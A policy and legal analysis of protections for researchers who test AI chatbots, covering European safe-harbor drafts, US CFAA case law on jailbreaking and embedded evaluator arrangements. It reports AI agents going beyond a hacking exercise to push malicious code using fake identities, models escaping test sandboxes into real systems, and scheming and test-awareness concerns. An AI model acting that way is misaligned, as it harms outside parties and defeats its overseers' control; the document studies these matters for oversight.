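The UK plan is the only one of the five with a "who" test. The advantage of such a test is that an accredited researcher knows before she starts that she meets that condition, while someone who relies on her good intentions finds out in court whether the judge believes her. But Jen Ellis, a policy consultant who advises the British government, told The Record that tying protection to a person's job or certificates would "criminalise the individual, not the act". Under such a test, two people could run the same scan and only one would have a defense.

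The other four texts would not exclude the unaffiliated researcher in AUDIT because of who she is. In Latvia, though, she would still have to find out who runs the chatbot, because Article 39(1) applies only if the operator is one of the regulated organizations, however important the chatbot has become. The British bill is similarly unclear. According to the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), Baroness Kidron proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the bill's list of digital services to find out whether the bill covers chatbots.

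Unlike the company promises, the annotation to Latvia's draft, an official explanation published with the text, bars organizations from using restrictive program terms to narrow the right to disclose. Under such a rule, if the law covered jailbreaks, a company could not accept reports about stolen passwords but exclude reports about jailbreaks. However, the annotation does not bind courts.

### When the flaw is a harmful answer

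All five texts use computer security terms such as "vulnerability" and "security gap". But in AUDIT, the system may be working as its engineers built it, with no security breach, and still give a teenager instructions for self-harm.

Whether that is a vulnerability depends on the type of finding. Belgium's law and the Latvian law that the draft would amend both implement the EU's NIS2 directive, which defines a vulnerability as a weakness or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. The EU defines cyber threats broadly, to include events and actions that could adversely affect a system's users or other people, as well as the system itself.

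A jailbreak fits this wording fairly well, because someone exploits a weakness to get past a safeguard. The real people's data in AUDIT fits even better, since disclosure of confidential information is a familiar security failure. Sycophancy and racist answers fit badly, because a chatbot can flatter a user into a bad decision without anyone exploiting anything, and the threat is hard to name. The researcher could therefore be protected by a Belgian-style defense at first and lose that protection when she moved to the next set of prompts.

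The necessity requirement creates a second problem for the researcher, similar to the one created by the duty to stop testing in the 2024 safe harbor proposal. A safeguard may fail only once in 2,000 attempts, so she needs thousands of prompts to measure the failure rate. A judge who applied the Latvian, Belgian or German test as if she were a burglar might conclude that the first harmful answer was enough and the rest of her 50,000 prompts were unnecessary. The drafters could solve this by permitting what is necessary to find a flaw and measure how often it occurs, but none of the texts mentions measuring frequency.

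A law about finding vulnerabilities also does little for the researcher in INTERNALS if she is only curious about how the model works, because she has no particular security gap in mind and may never find one to report. It is of little use to the nonprofit in OUTPUTS, which is looking for answers to publish, although the nonprofit may not be breaking any hacking law.

### Intent or outcome

*Policy Pulse* criticizes the Latvian draft mainly because a researcher can control her intentions and, within reason, her methods, but can't know how fragile someone else's system is. The ministry invited good-faith researchers to comment, and the annotation uses the phrase repeatedly, but Article 39(1) doesn't mention good faith. If a careful test makes a badly maintained server collapse, the researcher may lose her protection because of the server's condition.

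The annotation makes her position worse because she must be certain that an action is safe before taking it, and doubts count in favor of the organization she is testing. She may verify that a vulnerability exists but may not use it to see what damage it could do.

There is still a case for looking at outcomes. A hospital whose records become unavailable suffers the same harm whatever the tester intended. Server logs can show how much traffic she sent, whereas evidence of intent often consists of her own account and a few messages. The draft's wording is also milder than a pure outcome test, because it forbids actions that "endanger" a system. A court could read that as referring to the risk when she acted, not to what happened afterward. The annotation's requirement of certainty supports the opposite reading.

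An outcome test might even suit AUDIT better than an intent test. Large chatbots handle enormous numbers of requests, so 50,000 prompts over six weeks are unlikely to burden one. To meet the conditions on effects, the researcher would not have to persuade a judge that concern about flattery or racism is a security purpose. The personal data would be harder to explain. She could say that the chatbot disclosed it and she only wrote down the answer, but her prompts helped draw it out, and it could now leak from her copy too.

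*Policy Pulse* suggests a compromise. The law would require good intent, and bad effects would create a presumption against the researcher that she could rebut. An outage or a leak would still count as evidence, but she would not be liable for every accident. She would, however, have to pay a lawyer to rebut the presumption.

A separate weakness of the Latvian draft is that it doesn't amend section 241 of the Criminal Law. According to the annotation, access that follows the new rules would not be "arbitrary access" under that section, but a prosecutor or court could disagree. Germany's 2024 draft avoided this problem by putting the exemption inside the offense itself.

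### Bills written for AI

A law about AI could avoid the argument over vulnerabilities by naming safety research directly. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten bills on advanced AI from seven US states. Four have become law, in California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York. The bills require large developers to publish safety plans, reduce catastrophic risks and report incidents. None of the ten creates an offense for security researchers or makes them liable, and none contains a safe harbor for them.

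Disclose.io, which publishes *Policy Pulse* and campaigns for researchers' protection, was mainly concerned with people who use an AI model to test other systems, but its concern also applies to people who test the model itself. A legal duty to prevent cyberattacks gives a developer one more reason to refuse suspicious requests, and most of the bills give it no reason to check whether the user has permission for the work. Disclose.io calls this an inference and adds that AI companies refused such requests before the bills existed. The bills set high thresholds, at more than 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, but companies try to prevent such disasters by restricting the abilities that might contribute to them. An auditor's prompts can look like attempts to use those abilities.

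Connecticut's law comes closest to recognizing researchers. It defines a cyberattack as access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization" that impairs data or a system, so a test done with the owner's permission is not a cyberattack. This helps a consultant with a signed contract, but the researcher in AUDIT has no such permission and would have to rely on her prompts not impairing any data or system. Either way, the definition only describes what the developer must plan for, and the developer can still treat her testing as misuse and close her accounts.

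A 2024 proposal by Klyman and colleagues, published by the Federation of American Scientists (a policy research organization), does name AI safety research. They asked Congress for two things. The first was to amend a defense law that required the Pentagon to set up a bug bounty for AI models it was integrating into its operations. Their draft amendment would expand the program to "unsafe model behaviors in addition to security vulnerabilities". The European texts lack this phrase, which would cover the harmful answers in AUDIT. However, the amendment would apply only to models that the Pentagon is adopting, and it would expand what people may report without giving them a defense in court.

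Their second request was for that defense. The proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act contained a safe harbor for research on social media platforms, and they wanted Congress to extend it to generative AI because the wording probably left out services such as OpenAI's API. The memo includes bill text for the bounty but not for the safe harbor, so it does not settle the questions on which the European laws differ: whether an unaffiliated person qualifies, how her purpose matters, and what happens if her test does damage.

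A defense bill that the House passed in July 2026 would direct regulators to update contracting rules so that federal contractors can receive reports of "potential security vulnerabilities" in government systems they operate. *Policy Pulse* notes that the Senate's bill has no equivalent. The House provision concerns the organizations that receive reports and does not address people who report that a chatbot gives dangerous advice.

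### Attackers who claim to be researchers

The main objection to a statutory defense is that criminals would use it. In a House of Lords debate in March 2026, a speaker warned against an incentive that would allow "those people with malevolent intent to get off" (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). The British government reportedly has the same concern about a broad defense, which helps explain why its own plan is narrow.

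The defense in Amendment 164 would apply to section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act, which covers unauthorized access alone. Someone who breaks in to commit another crime or to impair a system could still be charged under sections 2 and 3, and a ransomware gang could still be charged with blackmail.

Drafters have also tried to write conditions that an attacker would find hard to meet. A duty to report to the system's owner is probably the most effective, because thieves do not normally contact the owner. Extortionists do, and Portugal's ban on profit addresses them. Limits on technique and rules on deleting data make it harder for someone to steal data and afterward claim that it was for research.

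These conditions also burden honest people. Belgium's rule on publication could bar a researcher from discussing what she finds. A researcher who wants a flaw repaired might also prefer not to report it to a government agency if the report could reach people who could exploit the flaw. Germany's 2024 draft named the federal cybersecurity agency as one possible recipient of reports, and a different draft law, from July 2026, would make that agency pass vulnerabilities to the foreign intelligence service, *Policy Pulse* reports.

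An older British proposal, Lord Arbuthnot's 2022 amendment, made legal protection depend partly on whether the owner would have consented to the test had they known the reasons for it (Parallel Parliament, *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Bill Debate*, 2022). That condition would exclude malicious intruders and protect someone who checks a small firm's website and tells the firm about a security flaw. But it would not protect a researcher whom the company dislikes. A chatbot company that bans red teaming in its terms has already refused consent, and knowing that the researcher planned to publish might make it more certain to refuse.

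CyberUp prefers general principles. According to Computer Weekly, these include taking all reasonable steps to minimize risk, acting honestly with the aim of improving security, and having qualifications and professional memberships that show competence. The last of these could bring back much of the UK plan's "who" test, although a judge would be freer to accept other evidence than under an accreditation rule. CyberUp's *Protecting legitimate cyber security activity* proposes leaving the details out of the Act and requiring courts to consider official guidance, which a ministry can update faster than Parliament can amend a law. Flexible guidance is useful in a field where methods change every year, but it leaves a researcher less certain about what will be lawful when her case comes to court.

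Experience abroad offers some reassurance that a legal defense would not hinder prosecutions. British industry representatives told The Record that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have less restrictive rules, and that none has reported trouble prosecuting cybercriminals as a result. But these representatives have an interest in the outcome, and they are describing only an absence of complaints. Their account is also more relevant to modest exemptions for security testing than to a broad one for AI research.

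Security law does not answer the AI version of this objection well. Someone who copies one record from a database can report the hole and delete the record, leaving little harm. But if someone persuades a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon, deleting the text does not remove the knowledge. That person could report the jailbreak truthfully, meet every deadline and still know how to make the weapon. Klyman and colleagues respond that safety testing adds no risk, because foreign adversaries will find the same flaws anyway. That is a good argument against keeping flaws secret, but it does not show that every additional person who obtains dangerous instructions is harmless.

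A drafter could treat such content separately. The defense might cover prompts about bias, flattery or self-harm for anyone who follows the conditions, but require prior approval for attempts to obtain weapons instructions. The researcher in AUDIT could then do most of her work without seeking approval. She would also need a court that understood her work. CyberUp suggests that judges could hear evidence from the UK Cyber Security Council, whose experts can explain a network scan but may know little about why measuring a chatbot's behavior takes 50,000 prompts.

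## The case for chosen and supervised researchers

A law could require prior approval for prompts that seek weapons instructions. Supporters of selection would extend prior approval to most deep testing of AI models. A company or public authority would choose the researchers, check their identities and plans, and give them more access than the public gets, under supervision. These researchers would need a legal defense less often because the system's owner would already have agreed to the test.

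### What outsiders cannot test

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that external testing needs the deeper access that embedded evaluators have. Apollo tests models for scheming, which means covertly working against the developer's intentions. It says that outside evaluators, until recently, usually got a model shortly before release. That was too late to catch problems like the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

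Apollo gives three reasons for looking earlier. A company often uses a model internally long before the public sees it, and a misaligned model could sabotage the training of its successor during that time. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Finally, a model that recognizes that it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, which is hard to detect from its answers alone.

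The researcher in AUDIT might learn little about any of this even from a million prompts. She is better placed to find out how the public version behaves, which an evaluator who works only on unreleased versions could miss.

But companies can't open their training records and internal tools to everyone. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators who hold such information become targets. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reported that attackers stole one of its API keys in March 2026 and ran up a substantial bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it treated both events as near misses and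 spent more on security. A researcher working from home would probably be easier to steal from, though each organization a company selects also gives attackers another target.

### When a test reaches strangers

The other main argument for supervision is that a test can harm people outside it. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave AI agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organizations on the internet, a total of 19 times. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to win approval for it. The project's maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

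AISI had left internet access on because a capable human attacker would have it, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within its scope. AISI warns that these were a few events under unusual conditions, and that it can't say how likely such behavior is elsewhere.

The incident is better evidence for supervision than for selection. AISI is a government evaluator that the companies trusted with unfiltered models, and its agents still reached strangers over four days before anyone noticed. AISI then contained the incident within about an hour. An independent researcher might have had no alarm and no colleagues to call, but she wouldn't have had the unfiltered models either. The chatbot in AUDIT also only returns text. The case for supervision is strongest when the system under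 test can act on the internet and its safeguards are off.

Choosing researchers, like giving them a safe harbor, doesn't bind third parties. Here those included the maintainer and GitHub, and the agents broke GitHub's terms. Who is legally responsible for an agent's acts is a question for hacking law. *Policy Pulse* asked who has to warn the people an agent targets. Nobody clearly has that duty, but AISI worked with GitHub to notify the users involved.

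### Examiners inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team has six people, who have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Сизов's Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), says they have roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues. It compares the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside the largest banks.

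OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organizations, which it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their assignments are narrower:

- **Apollo Research** has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They are looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains.
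- **METR** will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Within that run it sets its own priorities.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behavior such as deception and manipulation.
- **Goodfire**, an interpretability company, will analyze what happens inside OpenAI's models while they are in training.

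Goodfire will do the kind of work that the researcher in INTERNALS hopes to do on her phone, but by invitation and on a far larger scale. According to the description quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks this looks a lot like contract work, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

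Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of one of these agreements in some detail. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined. Transluce has access to the models' raw reasoning and to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

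Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI has therefore not kept the promise its chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-level access. OpenAI says the agreements fulfill a different promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, and he welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

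### What an assessor may publish

Anthropic used to have more control over what METR published. Under earlier terms, it could veto the whole of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. But they had seen only the company's internal risk report, so they had less confidential information to reveal.

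Under the October arrangement, Anthropic gave up the veto. Сизов reports that Anthropic can still require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, privileged legal communications and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it finds a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

Three weeks later, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, under broader terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic did not change METR's highest-level conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other AI developers.

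METR lists the important kinds of evidence it could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are. It also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers would most want to see this evidence for themselves, because competent people could disagree about what it means.

The power to redact didn't prevent disagreement, though. On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low but said the models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. An examiner who depended on Anthropic's goodwill might have left that out.

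Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That is a problem for the argument from depth, which rests largely on what happens before release. OpenAI must still let the full findings go to the safety committee of its foundation's board, which can act on them even if the public never sees them.

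Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes about AI risk, objects to relying on expert judgment that others can't check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature. A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against established rules, but AI companies don't make standardized claims about safety, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. If the methods are still in dispute, other scientists need the evidence to improve them more than they need a trusted expert's verdict.

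Anthropic concedes part of this. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. It presents the evaluators' published conclusions as a way to inform the public about evidence that Anthropic can't release in full. That is a fair answer for details that would help someone build a weapon or steal a model, but a weaker one for evidence that would mainly help a competitor. A company that fears an AI race could call helping a competitor a safety problem too, though.

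An audit of a public chatbot is easier to check because anyone with an account can repeat it if the terms allow. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said of the METR arrangement that repeatable tests and the evaluators' expertise matter as well as access.

### Who picks the examiners

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, written shortly after Anthropic's chief executive promised to bring in evaluators, Gyges (2026) complains mainly that Anthropic chose METR and can end the arrangement, whereas a bank can't dismiss an examiner who works for the regulator. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and too close to the people it examines. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges says that an accountant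 with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

METR's disagreement over the warning threshold is evidence that it can criticize Anthropic. The disagreement doesn't answer the complaint about power, because METR can publish that a threshold may have been crossed but can't make Anthropic act on it. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research warns that these assessments may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

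Anthropic replies that outside evaluators make its accountability "more verifiable" and do not reduce it. It says that it remains responsible for its models' safety and that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Payment is harder to rule out than equity, and Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding this work. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm that is another of its evaluators, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. A firm investing that much has a commercial reason to keep the relationship friendly. Transluce avoids this problem by accepting only computing costs, equipment and workspace from OpenAI, but an evaluator needs other funding to work on those terms.

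Even governments can't always require companies to submit their models for testing. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. British officials and researchers have no general right to examine a model before its release, so the company's decision was final. The United States has a testing framework that reportedly gives a government center up to 30 days with a model before release. But companies take part voluntarily, and according to *Policy Pulse*, the administration had finished the framework by early August but had not published it.

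### Restricted models and the 2026 pause

Companies also select who may use their most capable hacking models. In early September 2026, OpenAI rated its forthcoming GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, the first model to reach that level on the company's scale, and limited the advanced functions to users vetted through a program called Daybreak Blue. Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber only to "trusted defenders" through its Fairwind Program and said it was working with more than 650 partners. *Policy Pulse* noted at the time that neither company had published its admission criteria.

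These programs are mainly for people who defend other systems, but they also determine who can study the models. There is good reason to restrict access, since a tool that finds unknown security holes is as useful to an attacker as to a defender. *Policy Pulse* objects that private vetting lists tend to exclude independent researchers and the volunteers who maintain public software. An applicant who doesn't know the criteria can't tell whether the company rejected her because her security plan was weak or because it had never heard of her. Signers of Europe's voluntary code, by contrast, have to publish their selection criteria.

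A company that controls access can also suspend it. In July, earlier Anthropic models escaped from their test environments, reached the internet and got into the working systems of three organizations. Anthropic then paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models for several weeks. It also stopped its own cyber testing and some of its riskier training, so it didn't single out its critics.

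When Anthropic allowed outside tests again, it began requiring outsiders who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to use a hardened environment that has no internet access by default. It also added a filter meant to block escape attempts before they happen and arranged for METR to review the incidents. AISI reached a similar conclusion from its own accident and now requires its staff to justify internet access each time. Restricting access makes tests somewhat less realistic, because a model cut off from the internet may seem less dangerous than it would be in the hands of an attacker who is online. The timing is also a drawback, because outside testing became narrower in the same week that OpenAI and Google announced their most capable hacking models, as *Policy Pulse* points out.

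### Selection by a public authority

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, takes the choice of researchers away from the company. It lets "vetted researchers" obtain internal data from very large online platforms and search engines, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has designated.

The Digital Services Coordinator, a regulator in the country where the company has its EU base, decides which researchers qualify. Researchers may apply through the coordinator in their own country, which gives a first opinion. The company can't reject a researcher because it expects to dislike her findings. It can ask the regulator to change a request, but only if it doesn't have the data or if handing it over would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets.

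To qualify, researchers must:

- belong to a research organization, as EU copyright law defines it;
- be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the work;
- show that they can keep the data secure and confidential;
- show that they need the data, and that the request is proportionate, for a study of "systemic risks" in the EU or of how the company reduces them;
- publish the results free of charge.

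The first condition repeats the "who" test, which excludes the researcher in AUDIT. A public authority is a fairer judge than the company under study, but it doesn't help people whom the law requires it to reject.

Article 40 also has a more open route, for data that anyone can see on a platform. Researchers who use it don't need to belong to a research organization, though the conditions on independence, funding, security and necessity still apply. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data.

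Both routes give researchers data, but not a model's weights or permission to attack its safeguards, and a company can still close an account that sends harmful prompts. A vetted researcher might obtain valuable records of how often a chatbot gave teenagers advice on self-harm, but she would still need separate permission to provoke such answers herself.

Whether the Act covers a chatbot depends on designation. At the start of 2026 the Commission had designated no standalone chatbot. ChatGPT was the obvious candidate, because OpenAI had reported about 120 million monthly EU users of its search function, and the Commission was considering whether to treat it as a search engine. The Act applies more easily to a chatbot inside a designated platform. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation under the Act into X's use of the chatbot Grok.

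## Does US hacking law reach the testing of a deployed model?

Under American hacking law, whether an audit is legal depends on permission. Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in 1984 as a fairly narrow law against computer trespass. It has widened the Act several times since but never added a research exception, as *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) points out. A researcher's university job, careful methods and aim of making chatbots safer don't help her if she lacked permission to access the computer.

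### What the Act prohibits

The main offense, in section 1030(a)(2)(C), is obtaining information from a "protected computer" by deliberately getting into a computer "without authorization" or by using it in a way that "exceeds authorized access". Courts treat nearly any computer on the internet as protected, and reading something on a screen probably counts as obtaining it. Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar (2024) explain in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* that the person only has to have intended to gain access. The offense doesn't require intent to cause harm, and good faith is no defense.

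Someone acts "without authorization" if she has no permission to use the computer at all, for example if she gets in by guessing a password. She "exceeds authorized access" if she is allowed to use the computer but gets "information in the computer" that she isn't entitled to get. The researcher in AUDIT has working accounts, so the question is mostly whether she exceeded her access.

Section 1030(a)(5)(A) creates a separate offense for knowingly sending a program, information, code or command and thereby intentionally causing damage, which the Act defines as "any impairment to the integrity or availability" of data or a system. One appeals court found enough damage for a claim when a union's mass emails clogged a company's network. Courts generally don't count disclosure of information alone as damage. The prompts in AUDIT are unlikely to slow a large chatbot down, and a harmful answer that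 only the researcher sees doesn't change the model for anyone else. Albert and colleagues would worry more about a test that corrupted the answers other users get.

INTERNALS raises fewer problems under this Act because the model is on the researcher's own phone. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* quotes legal advice that "research that only accesses your own devices does not violate the CFAA". The encryption on the file falls under the copyright rules on digital locks.

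### What counts as permission

Until 2021, federal appeals courts disagreed about what it means to exceed authorized access. Four held that a person could do so by using a computer for an improper purpose, which usually meant breaking an agreement or a policy. Three others held that the person had to get around a technical barrier. An auditor who broke a chatbot's terms might therefore have committed a federal crime in much of the country.

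The Supreme Court rejected the improper-purpose view in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had taken money to look up a license plate in a police database that department policy allowed him to use only for work. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was allowed to reach those records and the policy limited only his reasons for doing so. Under the Court's gates-up-or-down test, a person either can or cannot enter a computer system, or a particular area within it. The Court warned that a broader reading would criminalize "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity".

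The terms of service in AUDIT look a lot like the police department's policy. The company gave the researcher an account and then told her what not to do with it. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) concludes that after *Van Buren* a company has no CFAA claim based only on a user's breach of a public website's terms. Some doubt remains because, as Wu (2026) notes in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, the Court left open whether limits other than a login count as gates.

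The facts of *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) are closer to AUDIT. Academics planned to create fake profiles on hiring websites, against the sites' terms, to test for discrimination. A federal trial court in Washington, D.C., ruled that this would not be a crime under the CFAA. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but auditors have relied on it. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer* (2022), an audit of YouTube's recommendations, cites both cases as reasons to think that breaking YouTube's terms is not a crime. It also says it is unclear whether the audit's own methods amounted to unauthorized access.

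In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that automatically copying web pages anyone can read is not access "without authorization". This ruling on hacking helps someone who collects chatbot conversations from public links more than it helps the researcher in AUDIT, who has to log in. It also did not protect hiQ from contract claims. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and using fake profiles, and the case ended in an agreed judgment with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction.

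The researcher has more reason to worry about *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power, a rival social network, had its users' consent to access their Facebook accounts, and it continued to do so after Facebook sent it a cease-and-desist letter. The Ninth Circuit held that the users' consent was not enough once Facebook had expressly revoked permission.

*Van Buren* and *Power Ventures* suggest that a company can't make an audit a crime just by having a rule against it, but may be able to do so by telling the auditor in writing to stay away. If the company in AUDIT closes the researcher's accounts and sends her such a notice, any account she opens afterward is probably unauthorized, even if she enters only harmless prompts. It is less clear whether an automated suspension notice has the same effect. Because she uses several accounts, she could easily receive one halfway through the study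 and have to decide whether the other accounts are still safe to use.

The campaign for a statutory defense has a good argument from US law, because the company controls the fact that matters most to the researcher's case and can change it after seeing what she has found.

### Prompting past a safeguard

Legal scholars disagree about whether a user who gets past a chatbot's safeguards has exceeded her authorized access. The safeguards exist to keep users from getting certain content, but they are not a login. A police database holds records that a user either may or may not open, whereas a chatbot generates each answer on the spot and sometimes refuses.

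*Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) examines eight kinds of attack on machine learning systems. Written while *Van Buren* was still before the Supreme Court, it applies each of the appeals courts' readings of section 1030(a)(2) to a hypothetical legitimate user of a paid image recognition service. Under the reading that requires bypassing a technical barrier, she could send queries and study the answers without violating the section, even if she fooled the model or inferred private facts about its training data, but she would violate it if she exploited flaws in the software around the model.

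Where breaking the terms of service was enough to violate the law, several of the same attacks became possible violations. Merely fooling the model was still not a violation, because the terms that Siva Kumar and colleagues assumed, based on Google's, didn't forbid it. Terms that prohibit bypassing safety mitigations, as OpenAI's education terms do, would change that result.

They predicted and hoped that the Court would adopt the narrow reading. They argued that companies that couldn't sue over broken terms would have to build better protections.

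The Court did rule narrowly, but three of the 2020 paper's four writers, Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, have since become less confident. They now think "a reasonable case can be made" that getting a language model to disregard its instructions violates the CFAA, even during good-faith testing. They are unsure how to identify the "areas" of a computer in a language model, which has no obvious equivalents of the files, folders and databases that *Van Buren* gives as examples.

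Albert and colleagues find support for two readings in the opinion. Some passages suggest that a person violates the law only if she enters an area closed to her. A researcher who types into the ordinary prompt box hasn't done that, whatever information she gets from the model. They compare her to a thief who talks through a closed door and tricks the person inside into giving away a secret, which may be wrong but isn't breaking in. Other passages refer only to obtaining information from areas that are "off limits". Under that reading, getting past a content filter might be enough to violate the law.

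Kilovaty (2024) takes a stricter view in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*. He argues that a safeguard is code that separates permitted content from forbidden content, so a user who deliberately bypasses it has accessed the system without authorization. He compares this to tricking a database into handing over restricted records. He admits that it is hard to say whether an AI safeguard is what Orin Kerr, a scholar of computer crime, calls a "real barrier" or a "speed bump". Kilovaty suggests that the law may need to look more at intent and at the content produced. His examples of such content are malicious code and sexual images of children.

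The entry reading seems stronger, at least for harmful answers. *Van Buren* was about which parts of a system a person may enter, and courts are supposed to resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favor. The Act's phrase "information in the computer" also fits harmful answers poorly. Unlike a license plate record, a racist answer doesn't exist until the chatbot writes it, so it is odd to say the company was keeping it in a restricted area. Kilovaty replies that it makes little difference whether the information was stored or generated. That may be right about the word "obtains", but it doesn't identify an area the user entered.

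The argument is weaker for personal data. If the chatbot repeats a real phone number from its training data, or part of another customer's conversation, the information existed before the researcher asked, and the company had good reason to keep it from her.

AUDIT comes out differently depending on the reading:

| What exceeds authorized access | Prompts that break the terms | Harmful answers | Real people's data |
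|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the terms (four appeals courts before 2021) | Violation | Violation | Violation |
| Entering a closed area | No violation | No violation | No violation |
| Obtaining off-limits information | No violation | Arguable | More likely a violation |
| Bypassing a coded safeguard (Kilovaty) | No violation if the safeguard holds | Violation | Violation if a safeguard blocked it |

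*Van Buren* has largely ruled out the reading in the top row, and the entry reading is the most likely of the rest to prevail. Under that reading, the researcher probably doesn't violate the Act while her accounts remain open. The number of accounts shouldn't change this by itself, because a cap on questions per user doesn't close any area of the system. But *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* calls the Act's application to attacks on AI "a significant open question", and a researcher could spend a lot on lawyers while a court resolved it.

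She would also have a free speech argument, because her prompts are in English. Albert and colleagues think a claim under the damage provision over a plain-language prompt would probably not survive constitutional review. The closest precedent is a 2008 case in which Boston's transit authority sued students under that provision because they planned a conference talk on how to ride the subway free. The judge indicated at a hearing that the authority's reading was too broad, but the case is weak precedent because it settled without a written opinion on the point.

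### Who does the accessing when an agent acts

Courts seldom had to discuss what "access" means until companies began selling AI agents that act on websites for their users. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, with an assistant that can shop for users. Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant, and Amazon sued in November 2025. In March 2026 a trial court granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, relying on *Power Ventures*.

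The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction in *Amazon v. Perplexity* on 4 August 2026. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and the court held that Perplexity's assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Perplexity's servers receive screenshots and send back instructions, but only the browser on the user's computer communicates with Amazon. The user is therefore the one who accesses Amazon's computers, and Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claim against Perplexity. The court also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal charges for using an agent to run an errand.

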